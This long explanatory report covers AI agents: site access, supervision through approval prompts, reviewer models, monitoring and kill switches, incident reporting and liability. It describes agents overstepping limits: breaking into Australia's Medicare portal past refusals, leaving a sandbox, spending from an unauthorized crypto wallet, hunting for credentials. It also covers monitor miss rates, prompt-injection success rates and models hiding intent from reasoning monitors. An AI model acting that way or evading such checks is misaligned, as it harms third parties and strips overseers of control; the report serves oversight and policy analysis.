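Supporters of admitting agents argue that customers may use their accounts with whatever tool they like, just as they may choose a browser or ask an assistant to shop for them. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, holds that the user operates the tool, not the provider. Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit also gave this side some weight, writing that an injunction would impair consumer choice.

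Companies answer that a login also gives access to their own systems, and that they have to deal with the damage if an agent misuses it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, sees merit in both positions. Operators need the power to refuse visitors so they can fend off attacks, but Goldman expects them to claim more of that power than they need. If every site could make its preferences legally binding, people might break the law by accident whenever they visited a site without studying its terms.

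A company's position on access also seems to depend on whether it wants to enter another company's platform or controls entry to its own. Meta wants Muse to shop at Amazon, while the European Commission has been investigating whether Meta broke antitrust law by restricting other companies' AI chatbots on WhatsApp, according to AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*.

A company has a stronger case for refusing agents that log in with customers' passwords if it offers an approved connection, because customers then have a safer way to use their agents. But whoever builds the connection decides what it can do. In 2019, a start-up called Cushion logged in to customers' bank accounts and used a chatbot to dispute fees, winning refunds of almost $1 million. One large bank threatened to block Cushion and urged it to use an approved intermediary. Cushion's founder, Paul Kesserwani, feared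 that using one would stop the company from contesting fees, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert*. The bank could reasonably object to an outsider holding its customers' passwords. But it also had no commercial reason to offer a connection that made its fees easier to dispute, and a read-only connection would have protected both the accounts and the fees.

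A regulator may partly decide which agents US banks must admit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 rule required banks to share account data with third parties that a customer had authorized, and barred them from charging for it. A court blocked enforcement, and the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. The bureau has not yet settled whether banks may charge or who counts as a customer's authorized representative, which could include an agent's provider. Because the rule covers only access to data, even a generous version that let an agent read a customer's balance would not require the bank to let it pay a bill.

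## Supervising an agent while it works

A site that admits the agent sees only its own part of the errand. The booking site can watch the agent choose a seat, but it doesn't know that the agent has also opened the user's mailbox. Only the user and the provider can follow the whole task, and they have six ways to supervise it:

| Means | Who watches | What they can see | How fast they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
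| Rules set beforehand | Nobody; software applies the rules | The kind of action, such as sending an email | Before the action |
| Approval prompt | The user | Whatever the prompt describes | Before the action, but the agent waits for an answer |
| Second model | A program the provider runs | The user's request and the proposed action | Before the action, usually without a noticeable wait |
| Log | The user, an employer or an investigator | The recorded actions | Hours or days later |
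| Live monitoring | The provider's programs, then its staff | Actions, and often the model's reasoning | Minutes to an hour |
| Halt | Whoever has noticed a problem | Nothing beyond what the other means have shown | Up to 35 seconds after the order, in OpenAI's research systems |

### Rules set beforehand

OpenAI's Dots start with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask. Users can add Custom Rules that set what a dot may do on its own, what needs approval and what it must never do, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. Users don't have to watch the dot afterwards, but they have to anticipate problems when they write the rules.

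A budget can leave it unclear whether the agent may buy without asking. "Buy a train ticket for under $200" could mean that the agent should go ahead once it finds one, or only that the user won't pay more. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling a dot explicitly that a budget isn't permission to buy. It also suggests applying this rule to every payment method, because a dot can use cards saved on shops' websites as well as ChatGPT Wallet.

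Custom Rules don't let users lift the read-only limit that OpenAI puts on the background research dots do without a prompt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. One early tester's dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it only after the tester approved. Dots can still save private notes during this research, and at launch users couldn't read or edit individual memories, so they could remove a bad note only by resetting the whole dot.

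### Approval prompts

Anthropic found from usage data that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. If they approved without regard to content, a harmful request would get through about 93% of the time, and an attack that needed two approvals would succeed about 86% of the time. But the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the agent's requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

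Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In newer usage data, ordinary users refused 3% of all prompts, dangerous or not. Late in a session, then, the testers did little better than people who don't read the prompts.

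The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people are on their own computers. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the study to justify a new default that replaces most prompts with an automatic check.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off entirely.

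The sandbox that cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% also helps with supervision. A programmer who would have faced 50 prompts in an afternoon now faces eight, and so may still be reading them when a dangerous one appears.

People take more care over larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections probably concern how to do the work, not safety, but they show that people read the plan. Approval is therefore most useful for actions that are rare, costly or hard to reverse, if the prompt describes them in plain words. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems by hand.

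For the train errand, two prompts would be enough, one before the purchase and one before the email. The user can judge a prompt like "Buy one non-refundable ticket for Friday at 9:10, $184 including the booking fee?" because it states the terms of the purchase, which "Allow the agent to click Continue?" leaves out. A checking program can't determine whether this user can accept a non-refundable ticket, so the user needs to approve the purchase.

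Experienced Claude Code users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This way of supervising suits someone who is at the screen and understands the work. It is little use for an agent that watches fares overnight. Anthropic also expects it to work less well as agents write more complicated commands and work in teams.

### A second model as reviewer

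OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a second model that takes over most approvals in their coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have required the user to answer 720 prompts.

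Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that checks the agent's actions, except for edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, since they might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the pages and files the agent has read, since they might contain planted instructions.

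The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about each action. This check is deliberately overcautious and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The reviewer then reasons about each flagged action, which reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4%. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user.

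The second look also lets more bad actions through. Anthropic collected 52 "overeager" actions from real sessions, in which the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorized. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. The full process missed nine of the 52, or 17%, so Anthropic reports that it catches about 83%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

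About one overeager action in six therefore still happens. The resulting harm depends on how often agents attempt such actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are overeager, the reviewer would stop about eight and miss two. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes. Those mistakes do little harm because the agent usually finds another way to proceed, but either of the two missed actions could delete a database.

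In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A programmer who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Similarly, a reviewer might mistake "sort out my Friday trip" for permission to cancel a hotel.

In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 89.0% of them, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

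Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. People may choose different settings for different kinds of work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

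Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran in Codex without restrictions, and in 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it, so the reviewer could make little difference.

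Dots have a similar check. Before a dot does something that could affect the user's accounts or share information, a separate review compares the action with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Muse's Sentinel does much the same for requests leaving the machine. The published results, however, come mainly from coding, where a command that deletes a database looks much the same at any company. Messages to colleagues are harder to review because a sentence that suits one person may offend another, and it is hard to tell from only the request and the draft how the recipient will react.

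A company can also combine the reviewer with a person, who then has fewer prompts to read. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before Anthropic released its own version. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack.

### Logs

The activity list for a dot, OpenAI's always-on agent, shows which jobs are in progress, scheduled or completed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. Lupa.cz's *OpenAI konečně v Česku spouští očekávanou novinku* reports that users can also open the dot's browser to see more detail and take over from the agent. In both cases, the user has to choose to check on the agent.

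Even a close reading of a log may not reveal an attack. If a planted instruction leads an agent to send data to an outside service, the log shows a successful request that the agent had permission to make. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect web pages and tool results as they arrive, even though this slows the agent down. An investigator would need a record of what the agent read as well as what it did. If the agent had access to a mailbox, that record would contain much of the user's private mail.

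OpenAI is previewing Private Safety Processing, a way around this conflict for business customers. Its automated review looks for patterns across related activity, whereas the older safeguards judge each request separately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. This could catch a theft that an agent carries out in many small, harmless-looking steps. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. A bank with its own security team can follow up these alerts, but a small business may have nobody to read them.

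### Live monitoring

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its most capable models while they work. Small programs called classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they detect something suspicious, an automated investigator reviews the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs such as unauthorized access or data theft. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the first sign. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

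OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. That is modest for a training run, but it would matter more to a provider running agents day and night for millions of people. This is a reason to run cheap classifiers on everything and use the expensive investigators only on what the classifiers flag.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July's break-in at Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The engineers already knew about this incident when they expanded the system, so the replay doesn't show how well the system would detect a different one. In the September incident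 that led OpenAI to pause training, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later.

Outside testers have found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which the company has since extended to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations and to its staff's use of Codex. OpenAI says it also monitors its frontier models in most settings where customers use them.

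Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's earlier research found this kind of monitoring doesn't eliminate all misbehavior and can lead a model to hide its intent. Anthropic's reviewer avoids this problem by judging only the model's actions. But it can't detect a harmful plan that appears in the reasoning while the actions still look innocent, so a provider has good reason to use both kinds of monitoring.

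### Stopping a running agent

In September, staff had to end the training run by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that the company now uses to stop such jobs. It doesn't rely on a job to shut itself down. Every job needs a steady supply of output from a model, and Control Room can cut off that supply:

1. When a researcher starts a job, it registers with Control Room and receives an ID.
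2. Each time the job asks a model for output, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program sends Control Room the ID with an order to end it.
5. The engines then refuse every further request from that job, whichever model it asks for.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for each job and change it often, so a safeguard in that code could easily break. The engines share a small amount of code that changes less often. Checking permissions for every request would overload the system, so the engines store recent permissions for a short time and may keep serving a job for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests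 until it is running again.

In 35 seconds, a browsing agent that takes five seconds per action could take seven more actions, enough to confirm a purchase and send an email. A coding agent that acts once a second could take 35, and a training job that runs 1,000 copies of that agent could take 35,000. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's other code may keep running after the model's output stops. If the agent had already started a script that sends 100 requests a second, the script would send 3,500 before the cutoff and could then continue unless the sandbox blocked its traffic or somebody shut it down too.

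Most of the delay is likely to come before the order. If the alert and the staff's review each take the full 30 minutes, the browsing agent has an hour, enough time for 720 actions. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would prevent only seven actions. Letting the monitoring program give the order automatically would save far more time, and OpenAI's system allows this for serious alerts, but a false alarm could then stop a valuable run. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were mistakes.

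Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems, so it can't stop a customer's dot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI says it can already withdraw models from its public service quickly, but doesn't say how quickly. Withdrawing a model would interrupt everyone who uses it. Built-in safeguards can pause or stop a single dot's work if they detect malicious instructions or behavior. The user can also take over the browser within moments if they are watching, but if they are asleep, the dot could run all night before they step in.

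A halt also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent is halted after paying for the train but before writing to the colleague, the user has a ticket the colleague doesn't know about. If the agent later starts the errand again, it may buy a second ticket, so the agent or its user first has to check the booking site to find out which steps went through.

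## Tracing harm, paying for it and setting common rules

After an agent does harm, someone has to identify and notify those affected, establish who authorized what, undo whatever is still reversible and decide who bears the loss. A user whose agent bought two tickets will see both on their card statement. But if an agent breaks into a website, the site's owner may not know until the agent's provider contacts them.

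### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent got around the portal's refusal of some of its requests. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, not patient histories, individual claims or bank details, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal information or deleted anything. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information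 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The public learned of the breach more than three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in, and nobody notices | 0 |
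| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing billions of past training and test runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |
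| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days before its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australian companies must disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). If OpenAI had faced the same limit, its email would have arrived by August 15, 26 days earlier. But the agency would still have gone 57 days without knowing, because a reporting deadline runs only from when the company discovers the incident. Better monitoring could have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

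The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had written to the agency's address for security tips from the public, which staff checked only once a day. The agency has also been slow to report its own data breaches. An audit found that it had reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

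Establishing who was behind the agent was easy only because OpenAI admitted it. The agency had failed to detect the intrusion. Identity binding, which links an agent to a legally responsible person or company, would have helped only if the portal had refused to serve visitors without it.

Punishing the company is harder because an agent can't have criminal intent. A prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge by the company that deployed it, even if the company hadn't directed or foreseen the break-in. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, expects that to be very difficult. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute anyway, arguing that OpenAI could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. The federal police didn't open an investigation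 because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. AI companies will have to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, and a new regulator will evaluate models and impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and hasn't said how quickly companies will have to report.

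It is also considering a criminal offense of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Britain has a similar offense for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Such a law would avoid Hattie's problem, because the court would examine OpenAI's precautions, not its intentions. Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. Otherwise they would have a reason not to search billions of old runs for evidence against themselves.

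### What a published list can show

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published accounts of 19 incidents by October 16. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, during a test on June 26, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from the wallet. In its recorded reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

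OpenAI set out its procedure on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

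The list is useful evidence of what kinds of failure occur and how long OpenAI takes to find them, but OpenAI warned that it doesn't show how often they occur, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A rate calculated from 19 incidents in a billion runs, about one in 50 million, would mean little because OpenAI may have missed some incidents and chooses which ones to publish. The cluster in May and June might also reflect which runs OpenAI reviewed most closely. The first six reports all came from training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents make mistakes such as buying the wrong ticket.

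An incident's absence from the list is even weaker evidence. Two outside researchers searching the internet found the 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German wiki. OpenAI had known about the incident but declined to disclose it, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make. They include who reports, who receives the reports, whether events that only could have caused harm count, and how anyone enforces the duty. OpenAI, the EU and Australia have made different choices:

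| | OpenAI's framework | EU code of practice | Australia's planned law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Misaligned behavior, whether or not it did harm | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Misaligned behavior and cyber incidents |
| Who receives the reports | The public, if OpenAI decides to publish | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Not yet settled |
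| Time limit | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | 5 days for a breach, 15 for other serious harm, once the company knows | Not yet settled |
| Who enforces it | Nobody outside OpenAI | EU authorities | The new regulator |

A dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the EU's categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU's system could therefore miss early signs of a problem that later does serious harm. OpenAI's framework covers such signs but lets the company decide whether to publish them. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring confidential reports of behavior that did no harm and public reports of behavior that did.

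### Who pays for the wrong ticket?

Most mistakes by personal agents will be too small for any regulator to investigate. In the train errand, the agent relied on a false review and bought a slow journey for $199 instead of the direct train for $184, and the user wants the $15 difference back.

The person who wrote the review should pay, but finding and suing them would cost far more than $15. The booking site sold the ticket it advertised. Under the law of most US states, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract, so the user can't cancel the ticket just because an agent bought it. US law generally protects a website from liability for what its visitors post, so the user would have a better claim if the booking site had written the review.

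The card issuer reverses charges for fraud and for goods that never arrive, but this ticket is valid and the user's own agent bought it. If the agent paid through AP2, the signed records would show that the purchase met the user's conditions, which would help the issuer and the booking site refuse a refund.

The remaining party that could pay is the agent's provider, whose software made the mistake. But the user accepted the provider's terms, and US courts rarely award damages for carelessness that causes only a financial loss. So the user pays unless somebody has promised to cover mistakes of this kind.

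A good argument for making the provider pay instead is that the provider can fix the weakness for every user at once. If one purchase in 1,000 went wrong by $15, refunds would cost the provider 1.5 cents per purchase. Investigating each claim would cost more than $15, so the provider might refund small claims without checking them and accept that some are false. But users who expect a refund may take less care with their instructions, and a provider that must pay for mistakes may interrupt its users with more approval prompts.

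For larger losses, a court might ask whether the provider could have foreseen the mistake. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found problems with the model staying within the scope of a task and seeking authorization. After such tests, a company would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have expected an agent to exceed its instructions.

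### When the customer gave the agent access

The user has much stronger rights if a thief takes the money. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, limits a customer's loss to $50 if they report a stolen debit card within two business days. If they report it later, they can lose $500 or more. But the rule covers only unauthorized transfers, which someone else makes without the customer's authority and which bring the customer no benefit.

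Regulation E doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it a card, password or other means of access. Under its official commentary, a customer who lets a family member or co-worker make transfers bears the full loss if that person exceeds their permission, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If the same reasoning applies to agents, a user who lets an agent log in to pay a $200 bill would bear the loss if it paid $2,000. Disconnecting the agent in Meta's or OpenAI's settings wouldn't end the user's responsibility, because the bank wouldn't know about it.

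The same reasoning may not apply, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an agent is neither. A bank could reply that the agent's provider is an organization, or that the agent is the customer's tool.

Prompt injection makes the answer even less certain. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief got the customer's password by fraud. Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent send $2,000 to a stranger. The customer could argue that the stranger started the transfer by fraud and that the customer gained nothing from it. The bank could answer that the stranger never had the password, and that the agent, which did, sent the money. Both readings are plausible, and the rule wasn't written with AI agents in mind.

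Banks are already preparing customers for the stricter reading. JPMorgan Chase says customers who authorize outside agents should understand the risks, including a potential transfer of liability, according to The Paypers (2026). Chase's terms from January 2027 will treat such an agent's instructions as the customer's own. US law doesn't let a bank's terms take away a customer's rights under the rules on electronic transfers, but those rights may not apply if the customer authorized the agent.

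A similar rule applies to credit cards. The holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, but a charge can count as authorized if the agent appeared to have permission. The personal-finance publisher Kiplinger compares using an agent to lending someone a credit card. It quotes Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, as saying that banks hold customers responsible for agents they have authorized. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent its own checking account with a limited balance, which makes it hard for the agent to spend more than that even if the law is unclear.

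According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. This protection comes closest to covering the $199 ticket, although American Express might not consider a purchase incorrect if it met all of the user's conditions. Link, the wallet that Muse uses, covers price drops and returns. If the user paid through Link, the price-drop cover wouldn't help, since the $199 fare never fell, but the returns cover might, if train tickets are eligible.

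### British and European rules

In Britain, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it in the way they had agreed with their bank. If the customer denies consenting, the bank can't necessarily prove otherwise just by showing that somebody used the right card or password. This may make a $240 purchase by an agent with a $200 limit easier to contest than in the US. But the bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, and it may argue that giving an agent the password was gross negligence.

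| What went wrong | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believed a false review and bought the $199 ticket | The user | The user |
| The agent bought a $240 ticket despite the $200 limit | The user, if they gave the agent the card | Depends on what the user and the bank had agreed |
| A thief used copied credit card details | The issuer or the merchant; the user owes at most $50 | The bank or the merchant; the user usually owes at most £35 |
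| The seller never supplied the ticket | The merchant, after a credit card dispute | The merchant, or the credit card company if the ticket cost more than £100 |

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so receiving banks have a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. The rules apply when a criminal deceives the customer, but it isn't clear whether they would also apply if the criminal deceived only the customer's agent.

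The EU's new product liability directive, which member states have to apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it could help someone whose agent deletes their family photos. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the extra $15. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

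### Undoing the action

Reversing a mistake can be cheaper than arguing about who should pay for it, if nobody has relied on it yet. For bookings made at least a week before the flight, US airlines must either let passengers cancel within 24 hours without penalty or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. This costs airlines little because they have time to resell the seat. A similar rule for train tickets would let a user check the agent's choice that evening and exchange it for the $184 ticket.

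A longer period would cost more. Suppose a booking site sells 10,000 tickets a day at $199 and lets users undo an agent's purchase until the train leaves. If users cancel 2% of the tickets too late for the site to resell the seats, it loses $39,800 a day and has to add about $4 to every other ticket to recover the money. Some travelers whose plans had changed would also blame their agents. The site would have trouble detecting these false claims, especially if the agent hadn't identified itself.

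Nobody can reverse the disclosure of information. OpenAI could delete its copy of the Medicare files, but the agency would have to trust that it had done so. The agency could make a repeat less likely, and the responsible minister asked it to move the portal's data from the old system to a better-protected government site. When an action cannot be undone, the only substitute is to preview it or ask for approval beforehand.

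### Insurance

Insurance suits losses that are too large for a user to absorb and too rare for a provider to budget for. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. But since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability cover.

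Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many agents might fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 users of one agent, and in a normal year one user in 1,000 loses $200. Claims come to $20,000 a year, or 20 cents per user. If an attacker then finds wording that hijacks 30% of these agents in a day, and each affected user loses $200, claims reach $6 million, 300 times the normal annual total. Home insurers reduce this risk by covering houses in different regions, but an insurer of agents can't diversify much if most agents run on one of a few models. It could limit its total payout for a single attack or offer lower premiums to users who set a spending cap.

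Insurers also need to know how often agents fail before they can set a sensible premium. Unlike a list of selected incidents, mandatory reports might provide this if they also included how many tasks the agents had attempted.

### Who should build the shared systems?

Identity checks, payment rules, incident reports and emergency stops all work better if providers share them. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan expects private companies to build most of them. Users prefer agents they can control, so providers gain from offering spending limits and undo functions. Companies also gain from protocols that let agents deal with websites and other agents, because these make agents more useful. Events in 2026 have largely supported this prediction, as companies led the development of signed requests,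 AP2, ChatGPT Wallet and Poppy.

A company may still build these systems to serve itself. Chan warns that default spending limits could be too high and undo functions hard to find. A company could also give some agents better access than others, a suspicion raised by *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Chan suggests that consumer protection agencies test new agents for such problems, and thinks governments should regulate only if they find evidence of failure.

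Chan expects companies to do too little about risks that spread across the economy, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on strangers. For example, several businesses might use agents from the same company to manage their stock, and one instruction planted on a supplier's website could hijack them all. Providers could pool anonymized records to spot such an attack early, but they may not want to share information with competitors.

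The Medicare breach shows a similar gap on a smaller scale. Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's customer in this episode, so it couldn't protect itself by choosing a more careful provider. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone. A common duty would keep a company that discloses breaches from looking worse than rivals that stay silent. The case for mandatory reporting is therefore stronger than the case for government payment or identity protocols, which companies already have reasons to build.

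Standards bodies can settle technical details, such as whether a price limit includes fees, but they can't force a shop to adopt a standard or a provider to admit a breach. NIST, the US standards institute, has also mostly taken a voluntary approach. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on securing agents in January 2026 and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February to support industry-led standards. NIST's concept paper on agent identity, also from February, proposed no binding rules.

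Governments can compel companies, as the EU did when it required banks to offer connections for reading accounts and making payments. Some shared systems also depend on government records. For a business's agent to prove the company's legal identity with an official ID, the government has to provide a way to check the ID, such as a public key. Chan considers this the one clear case for government involvement and thinks it would be cheap where digital IDs already exist. But governments may lack the technical skill to build good systems, and people may refuse to use them for fear of surveillance.

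Chan also raises the idea of a "circuit breaker" for agents, modeled on the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. US regulators standardized those rules only after the 1987 crash. OpenAI can already halt its own research jobs, but if a planted instruction hijacked agents from several providers at once, no single body could order them all to stop buying from the affected site. A circuit breaker would first need rules on who may give that order and on what evidence, since a false alarm could stop millions of people's agents from shopping.
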